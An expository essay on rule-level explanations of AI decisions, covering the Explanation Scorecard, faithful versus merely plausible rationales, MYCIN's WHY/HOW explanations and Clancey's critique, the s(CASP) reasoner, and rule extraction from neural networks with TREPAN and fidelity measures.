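# Decision rules, parse graphs and goal stacks as explanations of AI decisions

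## What separates a reason from a cue

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why a machine produced a given output. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace research in the field back more than forty years, to the early expert systems. Its recent revival has more to do with deep learning, which produces models that even their developers cannot interpret.

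Some explanations identify a cue, meaning a part of the input that the system responded to, such as a region of a photograph or one heavily weighted number in a table. A rule-level explanation states how the system decides, by giving a rule it applies, the structure it builds from its input or the goals it is pursuing. Someone who knows the rule can often work out what the system will do with the next case, which is rarely possible from the cue alone. This works only if the system really uses that rule, which is hard to check.

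### One loan, explained three ways

A hypothetical homeowner applies for a home equity line of credit, which is a loan drawn against the value of her house. She has 30 satisfactory "trades" (credit agreements), an external risk estimate of 74 and a revolving burden of 40. The external risk estimate combines several markers of credit risk into one score, where higher is better. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) defines the revolving burden as revolving balance divided by credit limit, so she is using 40% of her available credit. The system approves the loan, and she asks why.

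An answer by cue would tell an applicant that her external risk estimate and revolving burden weighed most. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) gives this type of explanation for a real low-scoring applicant, listing a total of 57 trades and an instalment burden of 68% as the main factors. The list shows the applicant which factors to look at, but on its own it doesn't show whether 50 trades would have been few enough, or whether a lower burden would have made up for the number of trades.

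A rule-based answer would be that the system approves a loan whenever an applicant has at least 23 satisfactory trades, an external risk estimate of at least 70 and a revolving burden of at most 63. The rule comes from *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at IBM. The word "whenever" makes it a decision rule, and lets the applicant work out that her burden could rise from 40 to 63 and she would still get the loan.

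A companion rule for people with shorter records passes applicants with at most 22 satisfactory trades, an estimate of at least 76 and a burden of at most 78. Comparing the two rules reveals an oddity that no ranking of inputs by weight would show. An applicant with 22 satisfactory trades, an estimate of 80 and a burden of 70 passes, but with one more satisfactory trade she would fail, because the limit on her burden would drop from 78 to 63.

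An answer by goal might be that the system is trying to keep the lender's expected losses under a limit. This example and its numbers are also invented. Suppose the limit is $2,000,000 and existing loans carry expected losses of $1,996,000. The expected loss on a new loan is the chance of default times the amount lent times the share the lender will not recover. For a $50,000 line with a 5% chance of default and 60% unrecoverable, that is 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = $1,500. The system can approve our applicant and one more with the same figures. A third would push the total to $2,000,500, so the system refuses. Neither the cue nor the rule could account for that refusal, since the third applicant has the same figures as the other two.

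Researchers also sort explanations by scope. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation local if it covers the decision on a single case and global if it covers the whole model. "Your burden of 40 is under the limit of 63" is local, while the pair of rules is global. This distinction is independent of the one between cues and rules, because a list of the inputs that matter most across all applicants is global but still only a list of cues.

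### The Explanation Scorecard

Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, included the step from cue to reason as one level of their Explanation Scorecard, which ranks explanations by how much they help a user make sense of an AI system. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) described the original version in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, written for the Explainable AI Program of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The 2023 version has seven levels. The last column below counts the systems at each level in the accompanying scoring study.

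| Level | Name | What the user gets | Systems (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surface features | What the AI looked at: heat maps, lists of weighted inputs | 9 |
| 2 | Instances of success | Cases it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | AI reasoning | How it decides | 6 |
| 5 | Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | 0 |
| 6 | Exploration | What would happen if some input were different | 12 |
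| 7 | Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system and its explanations | 2 |

The levels are only a ranking, so Level 6 is not twice as good as Level 3. A system's level is the highest that any part of its explanation reaches.

Level 4 is where explanations "go beyond cues and hints, to reasons". Its core is the decision rule, which Hoffman and colleagues describe as an expression of how the AI makes its determinations, and its purpose is to let the user think about when and why a decision was correct. The definition allows for several forms:

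- A categorisation rule puts a case into a class when certain conditions hold. Hoffman and colleagues reprint the loan rule as their example, with "below 63" where the original has "at most 63".
- Choice logic is the procedure by which a system picks one option over others, including its priorities and trade-offs. Hind and colleagues wrote one for tic-tac-toe: complete three in a row if possible, otherwise block the opponent, otherwise create a threat, otherwise take an empty square, with the centre before the corners.
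- A parse graph is a diagram of how a sentence, a scene or a sequence of actions was put together from parts according to a grammar. For "the dog chased the cat" it would join "chased" to "the cat" first, and then join the result to "the dog".
- A goal stack is an ordered record of the goals a system is pursuing, with the current subgoal on top. A program steering a frog across a river might have "jump to the next log" on top of "cross the river". On the Scorecard, a goal stack shows which goals were most active when the AI decided a particular case.

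Level 4 explanations can point to particular inputs or examples to show how the AI weighs them. They are often formal or semi-formal, but they can also be written entirely in ordinary text.

An earlier version of the scale, in the paper by Mueller and colleagues, had eight steps. One of them, "AI Reasoning", already included choice logic, decision rules, goal stacks and parse graphs as ways to see the AI's inner workings. The step just below it, "Mechanisms", covered general descriptions of how the AI works, usually a text that users read before they start. The 2023 version has no such step. That seems a loss, because describing how a system works differs from giving reasons for its decisions, and a rater with a separate step for each has to notice which one is on the screen.

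### How the raters used it

To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues did a keyword search for "explainable AI" and its variants and found 165 articles. They dropped reviews, opinion pieces and papers on formal interpretability, and kept those that contained machine-generated explanations. That left 33 articles describing 34 systems. The search was meant to cover 2019 to 2021, although several of the scored systems are older, and the sample dates from before chatbots that give their reasons in fluent prose were widely used.

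Two raters first agreed on only about half of the scores, partly because it was often unclear what should count as a success or a failure. Discussion raised their agreement to 70%. Then a third rater joined, and the group dropped the assumption that an explanation at one level must contain everything from the levels below. Agreement between pairs of raters now ranged from 70% to 87%, and a last round of discussion brought full consensus. However, the group was refining the definitions of Levels 4 to 7 while it scored, so a new team using the finished definitions might well disagree with some of the results. The totals are also inconsistent, with 11 reports at Levels 6 and 7 in the article's conclusion but 14 systems in the individual scores.

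Six systems reached Level 4: the loan system, a program that explains moves in the arcade game *Frogger*, a self-driving car, a tool that links gene activity to obesity, a predictor of hospital readmissions and a monitor for intensive care. The car's developers preloaded it with statements pairing actions and reasons for the events in its training data. The readmission tool prints short if-then programs that come from a surrogate, a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the outputs of an opaque one. The gene tool displays rules about genes but not how the software found them. None of the six short write-ups reports a check that the stated rule had produced the output.

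Cues and reasons were also hard to distinguish in some cases. One system labels organs in medical images and explains, for example, that organ 9 is the bladder because it is stretched and lies below the right kidney. The raters put this at Level 1. The explanation could be a decision rule, meaning that the system labels any organ that meets both conditions as the bladder, or it could just list two cues the system picked up in this one image.

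Only 11 of the 165 reports described experiments with human participants. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7%, included a human study. The two teams chose their papers in very different ways, which probably accounts for most of the difference between the two rates. Either way, developers usually rely on their own opinion as evidence that their explanations work.

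### Sounding like a reason and being one

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output. The Scorecard does not measure this, and two of the systems it scores show that a high level does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

In *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, hopping from log to log. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues wanted a program that plays the game to give reasons for its moves in plain English (*Automated Rationale Generation*, 2019). They asked 60 people to play and say aloud why they had made each move, pausing the game for ten seconds after every move so the players could talk. They collected remarks on more than 2,000 moves, then trained a neural network to translate a description of the board and the latest move into the sort of remark a player would make. One remark it generated was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

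That has all the features of a reason, including a goal, and the raters gave it Level 4. In the same entry, they noted that the statements did not describe how the agent works. Ehsan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent", and they present them as a fast and friendly substitute for a technical account. *Rationalization* (2017), an earlier paper on the technique, defines it as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

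The rationales are even further removed from the agent's decisions than the disclaimer suggests. The agent that Ehsan and colleagues had in mind learns a table of numbers, one for each move in each situation, and plays the move with the highest number. The network that writes the rationales receives the board, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left, but not the table. In the first rating study, 128 people judged the rationales, but human players had made the moves on the screen, so the text had no machine decision to describe. Participants still rated the generated rationales well above remarks picked at random, including on whether the rationales helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

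A second study, with 65 people, compared two versions of the generator. One worked from a small window around the frog, the same view that the agent needs to learn the game, and the other worked from the whole board. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. The whole-board version had more freedom to cite things that an agent playing from the small window could not have used, such as a log at the far edge of the screen.

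The opposite case comes from Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small strategy game in which an agent has to attack one of four quadrants of a map at each decision point. The agent had learned by trial and error which actions earn points. The designers split the points into six types, such as those for destroying an enemy fort and those lost for damaging a friendly one, and gave each type its own neural network. Each network forecasts how many points of its type will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent adds the six forecasts,

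Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a),

and takes the action with the highest total. To use invented numbers, if attacking a tank promises 60 points from enemy losses and −5 from friendly ones, and attacking a fort promises 90 and −40, the totals are 55 and 50 and the agent attacks the tank.

Some users saw these forecasts as bars, with one set for each action. Some saw saliency maps, which *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a way to highlight the inputs that most strongly influence a model's predictions. Anderson and colleagues made their maps by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each forecast changed.

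The Scorecard raters first thought that this display revealed the AI's reasoning. They later judged the bars and maps to be "just a number of different kinds of cues", and the system ended up at Level 3 because users also saw the agent fail. That judgment seems right for the maps but is hard to accept for the bars, which show the numbers that the agent adds up and compares. Together with the instruction to take the largest total, those numbers amount to choice logic. One participant worked this out and wrote that "whichever overall value is greater will be the action that the agent takes".

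The bars even exposed a defect. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side in situations where it was attacking enemies. It had learned its forecasts during a phase of random exploration, when it sometimes hit friendly units, and the forecasts still included those penalties after the exploration ended. Eight of the 124 participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars faithfully show each network's forecast, but not how the network arrives at it.

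So the text with no link to the decision scored higher than the numbers that determined it. The raters used the scale as intended, since it measures support for the user's own thinking, and a plausible sentence about logs gives a user plenty to think with. But Level 4 describes the form of an explanation, and a reader who takes it as a sign that the stated reason is the real one has been misled.

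The loan rule shows this more clearly, because the same wording has been faithful in one system and not obviously so in another. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a contest for explainable models of repayment, and an IBM team entered the two rules as its whole model. The rules predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and the entry won first place, according to Arya and colleagues. The rules are the reason for that system's decisions because nothing else computes the output.

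The system that the Scorecard raters scored used the rules in a different way. To teach a model to give explanations, Hind and colleagues needed examples with explanations attached. They ran the two rules over the contest's data, about 10,000 applications, changed the recorded outcome wherever it disagreed with the rules, and tagged each application with one of eight explanations. Then they trained a random forest, made up of 100 decision trees that vote, to produce the outcome and the tag together. The forest gave the right tag 99.4% of the time, though they concede that this figure may be artificially high because of how they made the data. The forest learned which tag goes with which applicant, and its trees could split on any column of the application, including columns that the rules never mention.

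Different rules can match the same data well. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) reports another rule set for the same applications, with an accuracy of 71%. Its main rule uses late payments and the age of the applicant's accounts. Different rules can also score well on fidelity, the share of cases in which a rule gives the same output as the model it describes.

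The forest offers a justification, a consideration that makes the decision acceptable to someone who knows the lender's policy. An account of what happened would instead name the steps that led to the output. Hind and colleagues chose justification deliberately. Their method tries to "replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" and does not try to describe the model's own process. A tag that is nearly always right may be enough for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. A regulator who suspects that the model relies on something unlawful needs the account of what happened, because the justification would be the same whether or not the suspicion was true.

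### What a check would look like

That account is hard to get for a large model, but Hind and colleagues also built a neural network that plays tic-tac-toe and is small enough to show what getting the account would involve. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, without anyone writing in rules. This network has 19 inputs, which record where the Xs and Os are and whose turn it is, 200 units in the middle, and 36 outputs, one for each combination of the nine squares with four reasons: Win, Block, Threat and Empty. On board positions it had not seen in training, it gave the correct reason 96.3% of the time.

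Suppose the network picks a corner and outputs "Block" as the reason. Its training examples came from the choice logic described earlier, in which "Block" means that the opponent was about to complete a row. The network may have picked the corner for a different reason, which is hard to check because its computation consists of roughly 11,000 unlabeled weights.

For any given board, each of the 200 middle units takes a numerical value, called its activation. A researcher could search the activations for a feature, meaning a direction in them that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Here, a feature might be a weighted sum of the 200 activations that rises whenever the opponent has two in a row. (People who work with tables of data use "feature" for an input column, which is closer to its meaning in the name of the Scorecard's Level 1.) One tool for the search is a probe, a small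 model trained to predict a property from the activations. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether the opponent threatens to win, the network contains that information.

The threat feature might still play no part in the choice of the corner. To find out, the researcher needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations to see whether the output changes. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a research strategy that combines such interventions with taking a network apart into its working components, and warns that it may take far more time and labour than developing a single explanation method. In the tic-tac-toe network, the researcher would take a board with a real threat on it, lower the threat feature to the level it has when there is no threat, and run the rest of the network as before. If the network now moves elsewhere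 and drops the word "Block", the stated reason has passed a serious test. If the word disappears but the move stays the same, the threat feature produced the label but something else determined the move, at least on that board.

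## Reading reasons from a system built of rules

The tic-tac-toe network is hard to check because nobody wrote its steps in terms a person can read, as people do when they build a system from explicit rules. The best-known early example of such a system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and choose drugs against them. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It asked the doctor questions one at a time, and the doctor could type WHY or HOW instead of answering.

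These commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's 1984 book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp code. The team realised that an English version would partly justify to a doctor the question MYCIN was asking, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

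### From a goal to a question

Every MYCIN consultation starts from Rule 092, which recommends treatment if some organism requires it. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe traces the goals that follow, starting with whether any organism requires treatment. Rule 090 covers organisms associated with significant disease, so the organism's significance becomes the next goal. Under Rule 038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body, so MYCIN next needs the site of the culture. No rule can determine the site, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

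This procedure is called backward chaining. The program takes a goal, finds the rules whose conclusions concern it, and turns the conditions of those rules into subgoals. It rejects a rule as soon as one condition fails. For laboratory results, it asks the doctor first and tries its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. For matters that a doctor would also have to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first. Every question therefore comes from a rule the program is trying to apply, except for a few standard questions that doctors expected at the start.

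As it runs, MYCIN builds a record called the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe in detail. Each node is a goal. It lists the question that MYCIN asked or the rules that it tried, and notes whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. A subgoal hangs below the rule that needed it. One branch of their example looks like this, in simplified form:

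- Goal: the identity of organism 1. Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: the category of organism 1, which Rule 003 needs. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the infection was acquired in hospital, which Rule 037 needs. No rules; the doctor answered question 15.

WHY climbs this tree and HOW descends it. At any moment, the open goals above the current question form a goal stack.

### Was the infection acquired in hospital?

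Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that starts at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY in reply.

MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. It first lists the conditions already met: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. It then shows the remaining condition, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If this is also true, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

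The doctor types WHY again, which moves the explanation up one level. MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity with Rule 003. That rule applies to cultures from a sterile source and proposes members of the category that match the organism on certain properties.

Next the doctor goes down the tree, typing HOW and the number of a condition to ask how MYCIN established it. For the claim that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11, so the chain ends at an answer the doctor typed.

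MYCIN can also use the tree to answer questions about what it did not conclude. In another example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds the one rule that could have identified streptococcus, Rule 033, and reports that the rule requires a spherical organism, but the organism in this case is a rod.

### Working out the certainty

The numbers in the dialogue are certainty factors, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). According to Shortliffe, MYCIN takes the certainty factor of a rule's least certain condition and multiplies it by the strength of the rule.

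Suppose the doctor answers question 15 with a plain "no", which counts as 1, and was equally sure of the stain and the shape. The weakest condition in Rule 037 is then the 0.8 for facultative. The rule's strength is also 0.8, so the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae gets

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The rule's other conclusion, *Pseudomonas*, gets a certainty of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. MYCIN treats a value as unknown unless its certainty is above 0.2, so *Pseudomonas* would not count without support from other rules.

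When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is X + Y(1 − X), regardless of the order of the rules. If a second rule supported the conclusion of Enterobacteriaceae with certainty 0.5, the combined certainty would be 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second figure from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case where eight or nine rules together support a conclusion at 0.999 and a single rule opposes it at 0.8. The result is 0.199, just under the threshold, so the one opposing rule cancels the effect of all the others. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two figures, which in this case gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99.

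The strengths are harder to interpret than to combine. Some came from published statistics, but most mixed how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to miss. The rule that suggests *Pseudomonas* in burn patients has extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who reads "(.8)" on the screen can't separate the likelihood from the danger.

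The rules' exact strengths also mattered less than they appear to in the display. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the strengths rounded to coarser scales. When positive strengths could only be 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the scheme's limits and recommended belief networks, which represent similar links but follow probability theory.

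### What makes the explanation faithful

MYCIN's answers are faithful because they report a record of the computation itself. When MYCIN displays Rule 037, it translates the same stored rule that it is evaluating, using an English template for each of the about 60 building blocks from which the team wrote its rules. When it reports that a condition has already been met, it reads what it stored when the condition was met. Rules that researchers fit to a neural network afterwards have no such link to the network's decisions.

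Shortliffe prints another version of Rule 037 that has no condition about hospitals. If the team had written its help text by hand, every change to a rule could have left the text out of date, but a translation of the stored rule changes along with it. A sceptic can also test the explanation by deleting Rule 037 and running the case again. If no other rule supports the Enterobacteriaceae, that conclusion should disappear. The equivalent test in a neural network is to intervene on activations, which someone first has to find and interpret.

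The guarantee does not cover explanations of MYCIN's rule interpreter, the program that decides which rule to try next, because MYCIN had no readable description of it. Scott and colleagues instead wrote a set of small programs, each of which answered one type of question and had the relevant facts about the interpreter built in. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating these programs, some answers could have become wrong.

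### The part that was not written in rules

MYCIN's choice of drugs was the first decision that WHY and HOW could not explain. Rule 092 ended by calling ordinary Lisp code, which listed the possible drugs and chose from them. The code weighed how likely each drug was to work, whether the patient was already taking it and how experts ranked it, then checked for reasons not to give it. None of this went through the rule interpreter. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* acknowledges that the program could not justify a particular treatment the way it justified a diagnosis.

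The code was also a mess. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, recalls that the team had patched it for one special case after another until its logic was too confusing to explain. He replaced it with a procedure in three steps:

1. Sort the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices.
2. Propose combinations in a fixed order, starting with a single first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first and one second choice.
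3. Accept the first combination that covers all the likeliest organisms, contains no two drugs of the same class and is safe for this patient.

The procedure was still mostly code, but it left a trace of each decision, and a separate program ordered the traces using a diagram of the steps. When a user asked why it had prescribed chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, the reply was that the drug is a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, that the organism was sensitive to it, that nothing ruled it out for this patient, and that it belonged to the smallest combination of drugs that covered everything. When a user asked why the program had not suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus in the same case, the reply included the step at which penicillin was eliminated, because it wasn't certain that the staphylococcus was sensitive to it.

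To explain its decisions faithfully, a program has to record them as it makes them, in steps that its users would recognise, but it doesn't have to consist of rules. The old code kept no record of its decisions, and adding one would not have helped much, because its steps made little sense to a doctor.

### Clancey's criticism

The more serious objection to MYCIN's explanations applies even where everything is in rules. Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the explanations taught them surprisingly little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he traces this to two kinds of knowledge that the rules left out.

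One is the reason for believing the rule, which he calls support. His example is "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is correct, and MYCIN could follow it exactly and report that it had done so. But its report would not include the reason for the rule, because that reason is not in the program. Tetracycline binds into growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which doctors and patients want to avoid.

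Someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline would cure it, curing the child matters more than avoiding stained teeth. MYCIN can't infer this, and neither can a student who has learned only the rule. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where unusual winds had carried the fungus to people who had never been to the valley where it lives. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, unlike a program that has only a rule about travel.

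Clancey accepts the objection that experts don't think through these steps either. He found that doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave hesitant reasons that they had plainly not used. The missing steps are also endless, because an account of the tetracycline rule could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds. He concludes that an explanation should stop when it reaches something the listener already understands. "It discolours the teeth" is enough for most people, because they already know why black teeth are undesirable.

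To show that this could work, he wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection: the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program's explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to a type of meningitis was that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences against infection.

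The other missing knowledge is strategy, meaning the plan that decides what to consider first. The alcoholism rule has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

WHY presents all of these conditions in the same way, though only the last is the medical evidence that the rule is about. The fourth, that the patient is over 17, is there so that MYCIN won't ask whether a child drinks, but a reader could easily take it as a sign of the disease. The first three set the context. Their order makes MYCIN establish meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only that order expresses this sensible plan of working from the general to the specific.

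In other places, the system's behavior has no plan behind it. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which the team entered them. A student who asks why MYCIN asked about crowded housing before alcohol may be looking for a medical reason that does not exist.

MYCIN's explanations are faithful despite both complaints, since the program did apply the rule and check the conditions in that order. Clancey argues that a complete and accurate record of what a program did can still leave out what its user most needs to know, because the people who wrote the rules never included it.

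### Adding what the rules left out

Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, which reworks MYCIN's rules to separate strategy from medical knowledge. Davis had already tried writing rules about which rules to use first. For a pelvic abscess, one of these puts rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning another group of bacteria. It controls the order but again omits the principle, which is to consider common causes first.

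NEOMYCIN contains such principles in general form. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a suspected disease. A separate table of medical facts lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, which the program looks up and considers in turn. It can then report that it asked a question to check unusual causes, a reason that a student can apply to other diseases.

To do this, the team had to spend many hours with the people who first wrote the rules, finding out what each condition was for. Some of the strategy also stayed hidden, because NEOMYCIN can't always explain the order in which its general rules run. None of the systems that Clancey compared stored the causes behind its medical rules, so the tetracycline problem remained.

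William Swartout took up that problem with XPLAIN, a program published in 1983 that gave advice on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He and colleagues at the University of Southern California extended the approach in a project called Explainable Expert Systems. They thought the reasons behind a rule get lost when a programmer writes it, so the system should record them at that point. They wrote down the facts of the field and the general principles for solving problems in it, and had a program derive the working code from both. That program recorded its design decisions for use in later explanations.

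If MYCIN's tetracycline rule had come about this way, the record would link it to a fact (tetracycline discolours growing teeth) and a principle (avoid drugs with harmful effects). WHY could then give the reason for the rule as well as the rule itself. However, developers have to build the system like this from the start, and the explanation will lack any reason that was missing from the original facts.

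In 1993 Clancey looked back on *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the paper in which he had first set out his criticism. By then he had moved away from the idea that a program could contain an expert's knowledge. He regarded a set of rules as a model that people build and interpret, and thought that experts know more than they can write down. On this view, adding support and strategy improves the model and therefore its explanations, but they still describe the model rather than how a doctor thinks.

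### A proof as the explanation

Programmers still build systems of this type, such as s(CASP), a reasoner that Joaquín Arias, Gopal Gupta and others have developed. Alexis Tudor and colleagues, including Arias and Gupta, argued in 2025 that it could be a basis for trustworthy AI, because language models can't reliably show how they reached an answer. Like MYCIN, s(CASP) starts from a goal and works backwards through rules. It uses strict logic instead of certainty factors, and it can return the proof as a tree, in English if the programmer supplies the wording.

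Suppose a simple program has only one rule, which is to avoid tetracycline if the patient is under 8. For a six-year-old patient, Ana, the program's proof is that Ana is 6 and 6 is less than 8. The proof is valid, but like MYCIN's rule, it doesn't include the reason young children should avoid the drug. Whoever writes the rules has to add that reason.

A more careful author writes three statements:

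- Avoid a drug if it causes an undesirable effect in the patient and there is no evidence that the patient's life is in danger.
- Tetracycline causes discoloured teeth in patients under 8.
- Discoloured teeth are an undesirable effect.

Now the proof shows that Ana should not have tetracycline because it would discolour her teeth, which is undesirable, and because there is no evidence that her life is in danger. It includes the cause and shows when the rule would be overridden. The reasoner is the same in both cases, so the better explanation comes entirely from the better rules.

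In the last step of the proof, "no evidence" means that s(CASP) tried to prove that Ana's life is in danger and failed. It would fail in the same way if her infection were mild or if nobody had entered her test results. To distinguish these cases, the program's author has to require an explicit statement that the infection is not dangerous, which s(CASP) also allows. The author is also responsible for the English, because s(CASP) fills sentence templates with names and numbers without checking that the sentences match the logic. A badly worded template can therefore turn a correct proof into a false explanation.

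## Fitting rules to a network's inputs and outputs

Unlike MYCIN, a trained neural network has no stored rules to translate into English. One way around this is to ignore the inside of the network, feed it inputs, note its answers, and look for rules that would have given the same answers. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect inputs, either real cases or invented ones.
2. Run the network on each input and record its answer.
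3. Fit a decision tree or a set of rules to those answers.
4. Measure how often the rules agree with the network on inputs held back from the fitting.
5. Prune the rules until a person can read them, then measure again.

The labels are the network's own decisions. If the network approved a borrower who later defaulted, the label is still "approve", because the surrogate is supposed to describe the network, including its mistakes. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying such explanations, does this in a few lines of Python. The code trains a network, replaces the true labels with the network's predictions, and uses them to train a decision tree at most three questions deep. Each path down the tree is a rule.

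Pruning rules shortens an explanation but can make it less accurate. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe this as a "central tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one", and point out that such an explanation always differs from how the system works. Deleting a rule from a surrogate does not change the network, and the only evidence for the rule is that the surrogate's answers match the network's.

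### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an early method of this kind. TREPAN addresses a weakness of ordinary tree-building programs. Every question in a tree divides the examples, so the questions near the bottom are based on only a few of them.

TREPAN can get more examples because the network will label any input. Suppose only 40 real applicants fit the branch for a revolving burden above 63 and fewer than 10 trades. TREPAN generates more by drawing a value for each column from that column's distribution in the training data, within the limits of the branch, and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

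To decide where to extend the tree, TREPAN gives each unfinished branch *n* a score:

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at a branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first.

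The questions in a TREPAN tree can take the form "do at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold?" To build one, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, sometimes raising *m* as well, as long as the question gets better at separating the network's answers. TREPAN ends a branch when it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs reaching that branch get the same answer. The tree can have at most 15 questions.

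Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
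| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees fitted to the network's answers predicted the correct labels better than the trees fitted directly to those labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, averaging 10 for protein-coding DNA against 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

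On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's outputs, so it is a decent classifier but a poorer description of the network. For about one sequence in seven, the tree explains an answer that the network did not give.

### The base-rate trap

For a model *f*, a surrogate *g* and a set of test inputs, fidelity is

fidelity(g) = (number of inputs where g and f give the same output) ÷ (number of inputs).

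A single rule *R* usually applies to only some of the inputs, so it needs other measures:

- coverage(R) = (number of inputs that meet R's conditions) ÷ (number of inputs)
- precision(R) = (number of inputs that meet R's conditions and get R's output from f) ÷ (number that meet R's conditions)
- length(R) = number of conditions in R

Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. The rule "approve everyone" then has a fidelity of 90%, covers every applicant and has a length of zero, so it scores well on all of these measures. But it is wrong about all 100 people the model refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

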